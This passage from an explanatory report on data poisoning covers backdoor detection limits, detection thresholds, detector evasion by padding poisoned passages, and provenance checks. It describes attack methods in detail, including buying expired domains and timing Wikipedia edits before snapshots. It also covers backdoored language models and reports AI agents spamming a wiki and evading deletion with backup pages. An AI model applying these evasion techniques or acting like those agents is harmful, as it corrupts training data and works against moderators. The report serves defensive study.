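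Here, the company never altered the training data, so even a perfect inspection of it would find nothing. This attack isn't data poisoning, and it requires control over how training runs, which someone who plants comments on web pages doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning alone probably wouldn't achieve the same secrecy, because earlier defences had found traces of it inside trained models.

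Later work extends these results. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to build backdoors in deep networks that stay hidden however much computing power the detector has, because the honest and backdoored models are close in total variation. The network must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses its input. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers whose weights the attacker edits directly. Both attacks again require access to more than the data.

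Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker limited to poisoning can't protect a trigger rule in this way if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the rule from the attacker's examples through ordinary training. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs could run the same training and learn the rule too.

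Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both the backdoored models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but had learned nothing that worked on new ones.

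The proof is reassuring about secret keys, but the defender in it reconstructs the secret rule from labelled examples of the trigger, which someone screening a new dataset usually lacks. The proof also excludes poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised using that rule, so it doesn't cover every clean-label attack.

### Detecting poison without finding the poisoned samples

Many weak signals may add up to strong evidence that a dataset is poisoned while providing little evidence about whether any one sample is.

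Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied how to tell whether a large collection of mostly ordinary test scores includes a few that are slightly raised. Their method, higher criticism, compares the number of scores above a cutoff with the number expected if every sample were clean. It measures the excess in standard deviations, repeats this over a range of cutoffs and takes the largest value. The defender doesn't need to know in advance how many samples are unusual or how unusual they are.

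In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated a million scores. They drew one in a thousand from a distribution with an average of 2, and the rest from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 repetitions, the results of higher criticism on these mixed scores were well separated from its results when all the scores came from that bell curve.

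Suppose these are a detector's suspicion scores, and the thousand raised ones belong to poisoned documents. About 1,350 documents would score above 3 in a clean corpus of this size, compared with about 1,508 in the poisoned corpus. The excess is more than four standard deviations, which is strong evidence of contamination. But only about 159 of the 1,508 would be poisoned, and the other 841 poisoned documents would score below 3. Raising the cutoff to 5 would make most of the flagged documents poisoned, but it would catch only one or two of the thousand.

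There are also cases in which even the dataset-level question has no reliable answer. Donoho and Jin worked out where that limit lies for very large collections. Write the poisoned share of *n* samples as *n*^(−s), and the average rise in a poisoned sample's score as √(2r ln *n*). When s is between 1/2 and 3/4, reliable detection requires

r > s − 1/2

The formula gives a rise of about 1.7 standard deviations for 250 poisoned documents in a million, and about 3.1 for 250 in a billion. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of very large *n*. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, as the Souly experiments suggest, then even detecting that some poison is present becomes harder as the corpus grows.

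These calculations assume that scores are independent and that the distribution of clean scores is known exactly. Web text contains many near-copies, whose scores are not independent. Small errors in the clean distribution are also easy to make. In the million-document example, a clean corpus would produce the same excess if 0.151% of its documents scored above 3 instead of the expected 0.135%. When Donoho and Jin applied the method to gene measurements, they had to rescale the scores because such data often doesn't match the theoretical curve.

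Ranking individual samples is easier in one respect, because the defender doesn't need to know what share of the data is poisoned. Blanchard and colleagues show that the best ranking comes from comparing how common each kind of sample is in the suspect data and in clean data. The order is the same for any poisoned share above zero. In the review example, favourable reviews are always more suspicious than unfavourable ones.

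The probability that a particular review is poisoned depends on the share of reviews that are poisoned. A favourable review has an 18% chance of being poisoned if the share is 10%, and a 27% chance if it is 20%. Both shares are consistent with the same data, so the defender can decide which reviews to check first without knowing how many to delete. "Choosing a threshold when poison is rare" covers that decision.

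### What a defender has to assume

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that any effective attack of a certain kind is detectable. This seems to contradict the impossibility result of Pichler and colleagues, but the assumptions differ. The detectability proof assumes a data source that was clean at some earlier point, and it covers only attacks that change the trained model's predictions. Such an attack must change the data, which the defender can compare with the earlier clean data.

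The guarantee is only that detection will do better than guessing, and it covers only attacks that alter existing examples in a labelled dataset. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out attacks that add new examples, as planted web comments do. A company that keeps a fixed, labelled dataset might reasonably rely on these assumptions. They are much less plausible for a new scrape of the web, where there may be no earlier clean copy and honest authors constantly change pages.

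Even a clean copy helps only if the defender compares the right features. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks that change how often two features occur together but not how often each occurs. For example, an attacker could pair a company's name with complaints more often without making either more common overall. A detector that checks features one at a time would miss this. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs to check and about 166 million groups of three, so a defender has to make assumptions about which combinations an attacker would use.

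Stronger assumptions about the attack can make up for not knowing Pb. Pichler and colleagues prove this for cases where the possible attacks are limited enough for a detector to learn, from clean samples alone, how to recognise data that doesn't belong. With enough clean samples, its error gets close to that of a detector that has both exact distributions. The earlier proposal to treat the trigger as the strongest feature in the dataset is one attempt to set such a limit. Any such assumption needs testing on clean data as well as on attacks. Pichler and colleagues point out that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, so their false-positive rates on clean models are unknown.

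A defender who hires someone else to train the model must also assume that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, and no check of the data can confirm this. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the defender could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the procedure correctly. Producing that proof would take much more computation than the training.

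## Choosing a threshold when poison is rare

A defender can use a ranking to decide which documents to examine first, but must still decide how many to remove. The usual method is to remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more poison but also more clean data. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on the base rate, the share of poisoned documents in the unfiltered data.

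### How likely a flagged document is to be poisoned

Write π for the base rate, r for the detector's recall and f for its false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. A share πr of all documents is poisoned and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is clean but flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is a case of Bayes' rule:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a document is poisoned are π to 1 − π. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, however rare the poison is.

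Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a backdoor in the Souly experiments. The defender's filter has a recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 246 | 4 | 250 |
| Clean | about 5.4 million | about 94.6 million | 99,999,750 |

A flag raises the odds that a document is poisoned 18-fold, from one in 400,000 to about one in 22,000. Poison is so rare that a flagged document is still almost certainly clean.

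(The example borrows its rates from Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, who averaged them over 19 attacks on image-text data. It is generous to their filter, which in one test missed the poison at every rate they tried below 5%. "Filtering data without verified examples" covers the filter.)

For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 2.5 in a million, some 22,000 times lower. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the defender would need to run the detector on about 1.2 million documents known to be clean and get no flags.

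The same filter does much better on fine-tuning datasets, which are smaller. Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 poisoned samples to plant their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a set of 10,000 examples, the filter would flag about 89 of them along with 535 clean examples, so one in seven flagged examples would be poisoned.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured this effect. They created poisoned conversations that train a chatbot to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, and diluted them with ordinary conversations. They asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were.

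| Share poisoned | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Precision halved, but the model may have been just as good at spotting poison. In all three rows, a top rating multiplied the odds of poison by between 15 and 23, about as much as a flag does in the 100-million-document example. The counts are tiny, so the close match is partly luck. Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest share, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when one in three flagged conversations is poisoned, but it wouldn't be if only one in 22,000 were.

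People run into the same problem. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral students in medicine searched for poisoned texts in pools of 200. Their performance was measured by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Their average F1 fell from 0.49 when the pool contained 20 poisoned texts to 0.09 when it contained two.

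### Removing flagged documents or reviewing them

If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, four poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the Souly experiments. This also deletes 5.4% of the clean data, which may be acceptable to a developer with plenty of text. Ordinary quality filtering removes much more. For example, FineWeb's pipeline kept only about a third of the web pages that passed its language check.

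Having people review the flagged documents would achieve almost nothing. At one minute each, 5.4 million documents would take 90,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work. A reviewer who read 500 a day would see a poisoned document about every 44 working days. If they recognised 14% of the poison they saw, roughly the share of clean-label attacks that annotators recognised in the earlier CIFAR-10 study, they would find less than one poisoned document a year.

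Whether to review a flagged document before deleting it also depends on what the document is worth. At these odds, deleting without review almost always loses only a clean document. Review is meant to avoid that loss, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than the document is worth. Few web pages are worth a minute of a reviewer's time, but a fine-tuning example that took an expert an hour to write probably is.

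### Weighing a missed poison against a lost document

A defender can make this comparison exact. Suppose a document has probability p of being poisoned. Keeping it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed poison. Removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a lost clean document. If ρ is the first cost divided by the second, removal is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ 1/(1 + ρ)

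Kumar and Sahaym (2026) use this rule in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* and credit it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the defender should remove only documents that are more likely than not to be poisoned. If missing a poisoned document is 99 times as harmful as removing a clean one, the threshold drops to 1%.

In the 100-million-document example, running the filter is worthwhile if a missed poisoned document costs at least 22,000 times as much as a lost clean one. Suppose a backdoor would cost $10 million to repair. Spread over 250 poisoned documents, that is $40,000 each, so the filter is worth running if a clean document is worth less than about $1.80. If the defender thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone has attacked the corpus, the break-even value falls to about 1.8 cents. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision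 depends on how likely an attack is, which the defender has to guess because it can't be estimated from the data.

The figure of one in 22,000 is also an average over everything the filter flags. Documents that score just above the threshold are less likely to be poisoned than those with the highest scores. So even if the filter is worth using overall, a defender could still save money by raising its threshold.

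The rule also treats every missed poisoned document as equally harmful, when the harm from one more depends on how many others got through. A defender might instead choose the largest attack they want to withstand and calculate the recall that requires. Leaving at most 100 poisoned documents, too few for the Souly backdoor, requires a recall of 60% against an attacker who plants 250, 90% against one who plants 1,000, and 99% against one who plants 10,000. A recall of 98.4% is therefore more than the defender needs against the smallest attack and slightly too little against the largest. However, the figure of 100 is based on one kind of backdoor, and others may need fewer documents.

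### Who loses the discarded documents

A filter with an overall false-positive rate of 5.4% can remove far more than 5.4% of some kinds of document. If one language makes up 2% of a corpus, for example, a filter could have that overall rate while removing 74% of the text in that language and 4% of everything else.

Uneven losses like this are likely, because many detectors look for unusual documents and rare material is unusual by definition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can give extreme scores to legitimate examples of rare things. When they ran it on data containing no poison, it removed between 5% and 10% of each single-source corpus, but 20% of one that combined several sources. They warn that unequal removal across sources could change the make-up of the remaining data.

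Filtering does the most harm to people whose subjects or languages had little data to begin with. A model can lose thousands of news reports about a football match without getting worse at answering questions about football, but a few hundred pages may be most of its data on a rare disease. The developer may not notice the harm, since standard tests concentrate on common subjects.

Under the cost rule, a clean document is worth more when there are few others like it. A developer could therefore measure removals separately for each language or source and set a higher threshold where data is scarce. Attackers could then hide poison in those languages or sources, so the developer would have to accept more risk there or spend more on other checks.

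Developers can also harm contributors by treating a flag as an accusation. Li and colleagues say that removing someone's data should not count as proof of bad intent. In the worked example, about 21,999 of every 22,000 accusations based on a flag alone would be wrong.

### Auditing a random sample

A defender could also skip the detector and have people read documents chosen at random. If inspectors recognise a share d of the poisoned documents they read, each document in the sample has a probability πd of exposing the attack. The chance that n documents expose nothing is

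(1 − πd)ⁿ

Setting this probability to 5% gives n ≈ 3/(πd). To rule out 250 poisoned documents in 100 million with 95% confidence, a defender whose inspectors never err would have to read about 1.2 million documents and find no poison. If the inspectors recognise only 14% of poison, the number rises to about 8.6 million.

That 14% comes from blurry pictures, but a study of text found a similar figure. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience in language research rated documents for suspiciousness without knowing which were poisoned. Their combined ratings flagged 14.7% of the documents from the paper's own attack, which was designed to read naturally, and 83.3% of those from a much cruder attack.

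The inspectors also flagged 7.3% of the ordinary documents, a false-alarm rate that would ruin the audit. Among 8.6 million documents, they would flag about 630,000 clean ones and perhaps three of the 21 poisoned ones. The calculation assumes that a clean corpus produces no flags, so the defender would need another way to tell poisoned documents from false alarms.

Better inspectors would help, but there is little evidence about them. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a pilot in which six doctoral students, who had all read the paper about the attack, looked for one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones. Two of the six found it, and at that recall the audit would still need about 3.6 million documents. The pilot's base rate of 1% was also 4,000 times the base rate here. AI inspectors may not do better. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents working with poisoned scientific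 datasets flagged the problem in only 6.0% of 450 runs, and no combination of agent and prompt exceeded 14.0%.

Small audits can measure common problems well, but they can't rule out rare ones. Zhang and colleagues read 322 Poison Fountain documents because that was enough to estimate the defect rate to within about five percentage points. If a defender read 322 documents from the 100-million-document corpus and found no poison, they could rule out only a poisoned share above about 0.9%, so the corpus could still contain more than 900,000 poisoned documents.

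Poison is 18 times as common in the flagged pile, so perfect inspectors sampling from it would need to read about 66,000 documents instead of 1.2 million random ones. But they would find only poison that the detector scores highly. A random audit requires so much more reading partly because it doesn't depend on the detector being right.

### When a good ranking gives bad decisions

The calculations above treat recall and the false-positive rate as fixed, but both can change when an attacker writes the poison differently. Kumar and Sahaym studied how this happens with detectors that screen the documents a language model looks up when it answers a question. These documents are not training data, but the detectors also have to turn a score into a decision.

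Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because it describes only the ranking, it does not measure whether the defender has chosen the right threshold.

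AUROC also barely reflects performance at the low false-positive rates that matter when poison is rare. A detector that catches nothing at false-positive rates below 2.5 in a million loses at most 0.0000025 in AUROC as a result.

Kumar and Sahaym trained their own detector and tested it on poisoned passages planted among medical abstracts. The passages were much shorter than the abstracts, and each contained the exact question it was meant to corrupt. The detector caught all of them. They then padded the passages to a normal length with shuffled words from clean documents. AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at the threshold it used.

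The detector had learned to treat short documents as suspicious. Padding lowered the poisoned passages' scores to below the threshold, but most still scored higher than the clean documents. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents, the detector would have missed 32.1% of the padded passages. When the researchers retrained it without information about length, it missed only 2.6% at its normal threshold.

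This is a loss of calibration. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 20% of the documents it scores at 0.2 are poisoned. The cost rule depends on calibration because it compares each score with a fixed probability.

A change in base rate can make a detector miscalibrated even if the attacker does nothing clever. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of clean and poisoned documents, and it gives a new document a 99.9% probability of being poisoned. In the 100-million-document corpus, the correct probability would be about 0.25%. The defender could correct the score with Bayes' rule, but only by assuming a base rate.

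A loss of signal is worse, because the detector no longer reliably ranks poison above clean passages, and no threshold can fix that. In the study's hardest test on general questions, the researchers took genuine passages, changed only the fact they wanted to corrupt and matched the usual length. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.518, and it missed 94.8% of the poison. The system still retrieved 86% of the poisoned passages for the intended question, so they could still be useful to an attacker.

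Some detectors of poisoned training data separate poisoned from clean examples too poorly for a different threshold to help. *Train in Vain* tested a classifier on code that its method had altered, and any threshold that caught more of the altered programs also flagged too many ordinary ones, in the worst case all of them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and set each anomaly detector to flag the top 2%, roughly the true poisoned share. Most detector configurations caught no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 of 0.378. This cutoff depends only on rank and doesn't need calibrated scores, so the detectors must have ranked clean examples above many of the poisoned ones.

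The difference matters because a defender can partly repair lost calibration. Kumar and Sahaym reset the threshold using the scores of clean documents, in a version of the medical test padded with ordinary prose. The miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the detector flagged another 1.5% of clean documents. The same repair had almost no effect when they had removed both the length difference and the repeated question. In both cases, a defender without labelled poison would see only that the detector flags very little.

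The study was small, with 40 test questions for each of four document collections, and the worst failure was in the researchers' own detector. A different type of model, given the same information about each document, missed none of the padded poison. The 98.6% figure is therefore a warning that a detector with a high AUROC can still fail badly, and other detectors may well do better.

### What a detection claim should report

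A claim about a defence should at least state the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the developer intends to use, and how they chose that threshold. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences gave no such false-positive rate. A low miss rate means little without it. On one collection of financial documents, a published filter missed only 0.9% of the poison but removed 66.5% of the clean documents.

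Readers also need to know how the researchers made the poison. Eight of the 21 evaluations used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word, and another five used poison with an unusual length or repeated text. In one of those, counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Researchers can find out whether a detector relies on such giveaways by removing them and testing again, provided they check that the altered poison still works as an attack.

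When poison is easy to detect, a test can also fail to show that one threshold is better than another. Kumar and Sahaym compared three ways of setting the threshold in 26 combinations of document collection and attack. In 12 of them, all three led to identical decisions, mostly because nearly every score was close to 0 or 1.

Claims about detecting poison in training data should also include the expected precision at a realistic base rate, the share of data removed from each source or language, and the result on a dataset with no poison.

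*SCR* (2026) describes a detector for poisoned images and reports more than most papers. The detector had a recall of at least 98% in every test and an average false-positive rate below 2% on each of three datasets. In one test against an attack designed to evade detection, it wrongly flagged 0.30% of clean images, while a competing method flagged 33.43%. It also removed nothing from the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets. This is encouraging, but three clean datasets are too few to establish how often the detector raises a false alarm. A detector that raised one on 60% of clean datasets would still pass three in a row about 6% of the time.

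## Checking where the data came from

A detector examines a document's content. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who supplied it and whether it has changed since, so it provides separate evidence. In the earlier example of cats in hats, it could show that one account uploaded all the pictures.

Source checks can also rule out some attacks without assuming anything about what poisoned data looks like. For example, if a file is identical to the copy a developer approved last month, nobody has poisoned it since then.

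### From inventory to training run

A team would start by listing every source it uses, including datasets and pretrained models built by others. The list also has to include the sources those datasets and models were built from. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, a larger list of captioned web images, so poison in the larger collection can reach people who know only about the smaller one.

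*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued in 2026 by New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ) with agencies from seven other countries, calls this kind of inventory an AI bill of materials. Tools for it are still immature. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), the software inventory formats SPDX and CycloneDX can both store a code for checking that a file is unchanged, but neither has a systematic way to record how a dataset developed over time. *TAIBOM* proposes signed declarations for each dataset instead.

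Next, the team records who supplied each item and when. For web text, it records the address and the date of the crawl, and for fine-tuning examples, the account of the person who wrote them. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only log, in which people can add entries but can't alter old ones. If someone crops an image, they log the cropped version as a new entry and note the change. These records also let the team remove one supplier's data after an incident.

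The third step is to take a snapshot of the data, then hash and sign it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces it too. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters. Here are the first 16 for two tiny files that differ by one capital letter:

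| Contents of the file | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

Changing one label in a dataset of a billion examples would alter its hash just as thoroughly.

A hash alone doesn't help if the attacker can replace it. Suppose a supplier keeps a dataset and its hash on the same server. An intruder changes one label, computes the hash of the altered file and uploads both. Everyone who downloads the file will then find that it matches the hash.

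A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs the original hash with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. The intruder can compute a new hash for the altered file but can't sign it, so the check fails.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a way to check both the whole dataset and each sample in it. The developer hashes every sample's identifier, label and files, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single hash remains. Changing any label changes that final hash. Checking one sample requires only the hashes along its path to the final hash, about 27 in a dataset of 100 million samples.

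The fourth step is to verify the data at download and just before training, because someone could alter it in between. Under the NSA guidance, if the second check fails, developers should abort the training run and audit the entire database. Software, not people, should compare the hashes. LevelBlue, a security company, cites a 2020 experiment in which more than a third of participants failed to notice a wrong hash when they compared two by eye.

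Checking is cheap when one host stores the complete dataset. On the sharing site Hugging Face, for example, the stored name of each large file is its SHA-256 hash, as a staff member explained in reply to jwkirchenbauer's *File checksums*. (This still relies on Hugging Face itself, which a supplier's own signature would not.)

Finally, the team restricts who may write to the approved copy. Someone who adds data shouldn't also be able to approve it, and the training program needs only read permission. The NSA guidance recommends that whoever makes a change sign it, so that no single person can alter the data without being detected.

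### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how exposed datasets were without these checks. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Its publisher doesn't distribute the images, so each user has to download them from the original websites, perhaps years later, when some of the domains have expired and are for sale. An attacker can buy those domains and swap the images. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the people who built the dataset and the people who download it see different content.

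In May and August 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets distributed as lists of image addresses. Expired domains had hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. By buying those that offered the most images per dollar, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some of the domains had already lapsed.

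The team bought six domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. For a year, they logged the requests and returned an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. By this strict definition, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

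Someone who buys a domain controls the images it serves but not their captions, which stay in the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose addresses whose captions already suited the attack. To make a model label one picture "apple", for example, an attacker finds 1,000 buyable addresses whose captions mention apples and serves that picture at all of them. The researchers simulated this on a private copy of LAION-400M for ten labels. The trained model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the chosen pictures, although each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset.

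They also searched for signs of real attacks by looking for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. They found none, apart from a domain reseller that was serving advertisements.

The proposed fix is to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image alongside its address and discard any download that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the hashes date from before it, but it also discards a lot of clean data. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals, so the check would have discarded 62% of the available images. Since the researchers had found no attack on this dataset, practically all of the discarded images would have been harmless, such as pictures that a website had resized.

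Checking images with a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But attackers can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

Six of the ten datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. Adoption is weaker than this sounds, though:

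- The LAION-400M hashes are optional, because many users would rather have the extra images.
- Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.
- Two older collections of faces had included hashes for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

The timing of the hash matters too. LAION-400M's original image files no longer existed when Carlini and colleagues did their work, so its hashes must come from a later download. Any image an attacker had replaced before that download would pass the check.

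### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack in the same paper, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. A malicious edit present when the snapshot program copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live site.

The attacker therefore has to predict when the program will reach a given article. In 2022 it ran on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several instances of it worked through the articles in order of ID number at a steady pace. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time. An article copied five hours into one snapshot would probably be copied about five hours into the next. In most cases, the researchers' predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

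"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to measure how long reversions took, without making any edits. About 32% took more than an hour. Combining this with the uncertainty in predicting when a Wikipedia snapshot would capture each article, the paper estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

The NSA guidance overstates this result when it reports an ability to poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues say that bans and limits on editing speed would probably prevent anything on that scale. The figure is better read as the chance that a single edit succeeds. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, which would be hard to make in a day unnoticed. An attacker who needs only a few articles has a much easier task and can try again if an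 editor reverts the first attempt. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

One proposed fix is to copy the articles in random order. If the process takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, an attacker who makes one edit per article would fail on about 89.5% of them. The other is to hold the snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, extending this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Both fixes work less well on pages that few people watch, and neither stops an edit that looks fine to a human reader.

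Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, but apparently for other reasons. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker, Wikimedia ended the mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new export system. The entry mentions neither a random order nor a delay for review. Monthly snapshots give attackers half as many opportunities each year, but they don't make any one attempt less likely to work.

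The new system also uses a table of current page versions that Wikimedia updates daily, according to an earlier Wikimedia Phabricator entry from 2025. The timings measured in 2022 may therefore no longer apply, and an attacker would have to work out when Wikimedia copies each page into that table. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs people to the new files.

### Official guidance

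The NSA guidance of May 2025 recommends the fixes that Carlini and colleagues proposed for both attacks. It also recommends that maintainers of address lists regularly download the content themselves and remove or review anything that has changed.

General web crawls are harder to check because there is no approved original to compare a page with and no trusted editor to review changes. The guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard every photograph that appears in only one place, which probably includes most of what small websites publish.

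The guidance also recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data properly shouldn't use it until there are better ways of establishing trust. This may be realistic for a hospital training a small model on its own records, but developers of large language models take most of their text from the web, so they could hardly follow this advice.

It also encourages buyers to demand a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier that has never looked for poison could sign it honestly.

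The 2026 guidance from New Zealand and its partners is the closest to a successor, although it covers the whole AI supply chain and doesn't replace the earlier document. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the first version in October 2025. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) lists quarantine and testing among the main additions in March 2026. A developer should put outside data on an isolated system, scan it automatically for poison and other malicious content, and move it to internal systems only after it passes.

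Quarantine should work well against malware, which could otherwise spread from the data to the developer's other systems. But it stops poisoned data only when the scan detects it, and earlier sections describe how much a scan can miss.

### What a clean record proves

At best, these checks prove that the data came from the stated source and that nobody has changed it since the source signed it. NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledge that hashes and signatures can't reveal anything that happened before publication. The checks also don't show that the data is true or that the supplier meant well. The NSA guidance similarly says that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, help establish whether the file is authentic but not whether its content is true.

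If an attacker takes over a trusted contributor's account, the log will list the attacker's data under the contributor's name, and the signature will be valid if the account can sign data automatically. The contributor may not know this is happening. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes how malicious code running in an editor's browser can make edits from that person's account without their approval. Requiring a second person to approve each batch would make this harder. Once the team discovers the theft, it can use the dates in the log to separate the contributor's earlier work from everything that needs checking again.

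A dishonest contractor can pass every check without stealing anything. They are authorised to write examples, and they sign them with a genuine key and deliver them unaltered. The hash then confirms only that the poisoned examples reached the training run exactly as the contractor wrote them. Provenance still makes the contractor accountable, because the team can trace a poisoned example back to them. Knowing this may deter someone who wants to keep their job, but probably not someone using a false identity.

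Checking a page's address and hash won't catch a malicious comment that an outsider posted on a reputable site. If a newspaper's website served the page, the address is right and the hash matches, even though the newspaper didn't write the comment. A developer who trusts the whole page because of the newspaper's reputation is also trusting everyone who can post there. Graf and colleagues studied this attack, and their figures imply that a comment already planted on a crawled page has about a 4% chance of reaching a training set.

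Recording the article and its comments as separate sources could solve part of this problem. The developer would have to separate them while the page's layout is still available, since text extraction often turns the page into one continuous document. Removing all comments would be simpler, but it would discard a lot of ordinary conversation, including forum answers that people can't find anywhere else.

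### Caps, delays and trust scores

If a team can't tell whether a source is honest, it can still limit the damage that source could do, for example by capping how much of the dataset any one source may contribute.

If LAION-400M had allowed at most 100 images per domain, an attacker who wanted 40,000 images would have needed 400 domains. At an invented price of $10 each, the cost would have risen from $60 to $4,000. But the attack on a single label used only 1,000 images, so ten domains and $100 would have been enough, provided the images had suitable captions. A cap makes large attacks expensive, but it does much less against attacks that need only a small, fixed number of samples. It also fails if the attacker can create new accounts for free.

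The effect on small contributors depends on what the team counts as one source. If it counts domains, thousands of independent writers on the same blogging platform share one allowance, while an attacker with ten domains gets ten. A fixed cap can also disproportionately harm smaller languages. Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do, so limiting Wikipedia's contribution could remove much of the text available in some languages. Setting the cap separately for each language would avoid some of this loss but leave those languages more dependent on a source that is often easier to poison.

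A delay before new material enters the dataset gives other people time to find problems, but it works only if someone is looking. In May 2026, according to the software developer Willison, AI agents began posting lists of links on a dormant German wiki for programmers. A moderator noticed nine days later, so a one-day delay would have let most of the early spam through. The agents returned in mid-June and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When a moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents responded by making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

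Longer delays would catch more poisoned data, but the model's training data would cover less of recent events. The effect on contributors depends on whether the delay applies to everyone. If a team exempts its established suppliers, only newcomers have to wait, and a new contractor who gets paid when the team accepts the work may not be able to afford the wait.

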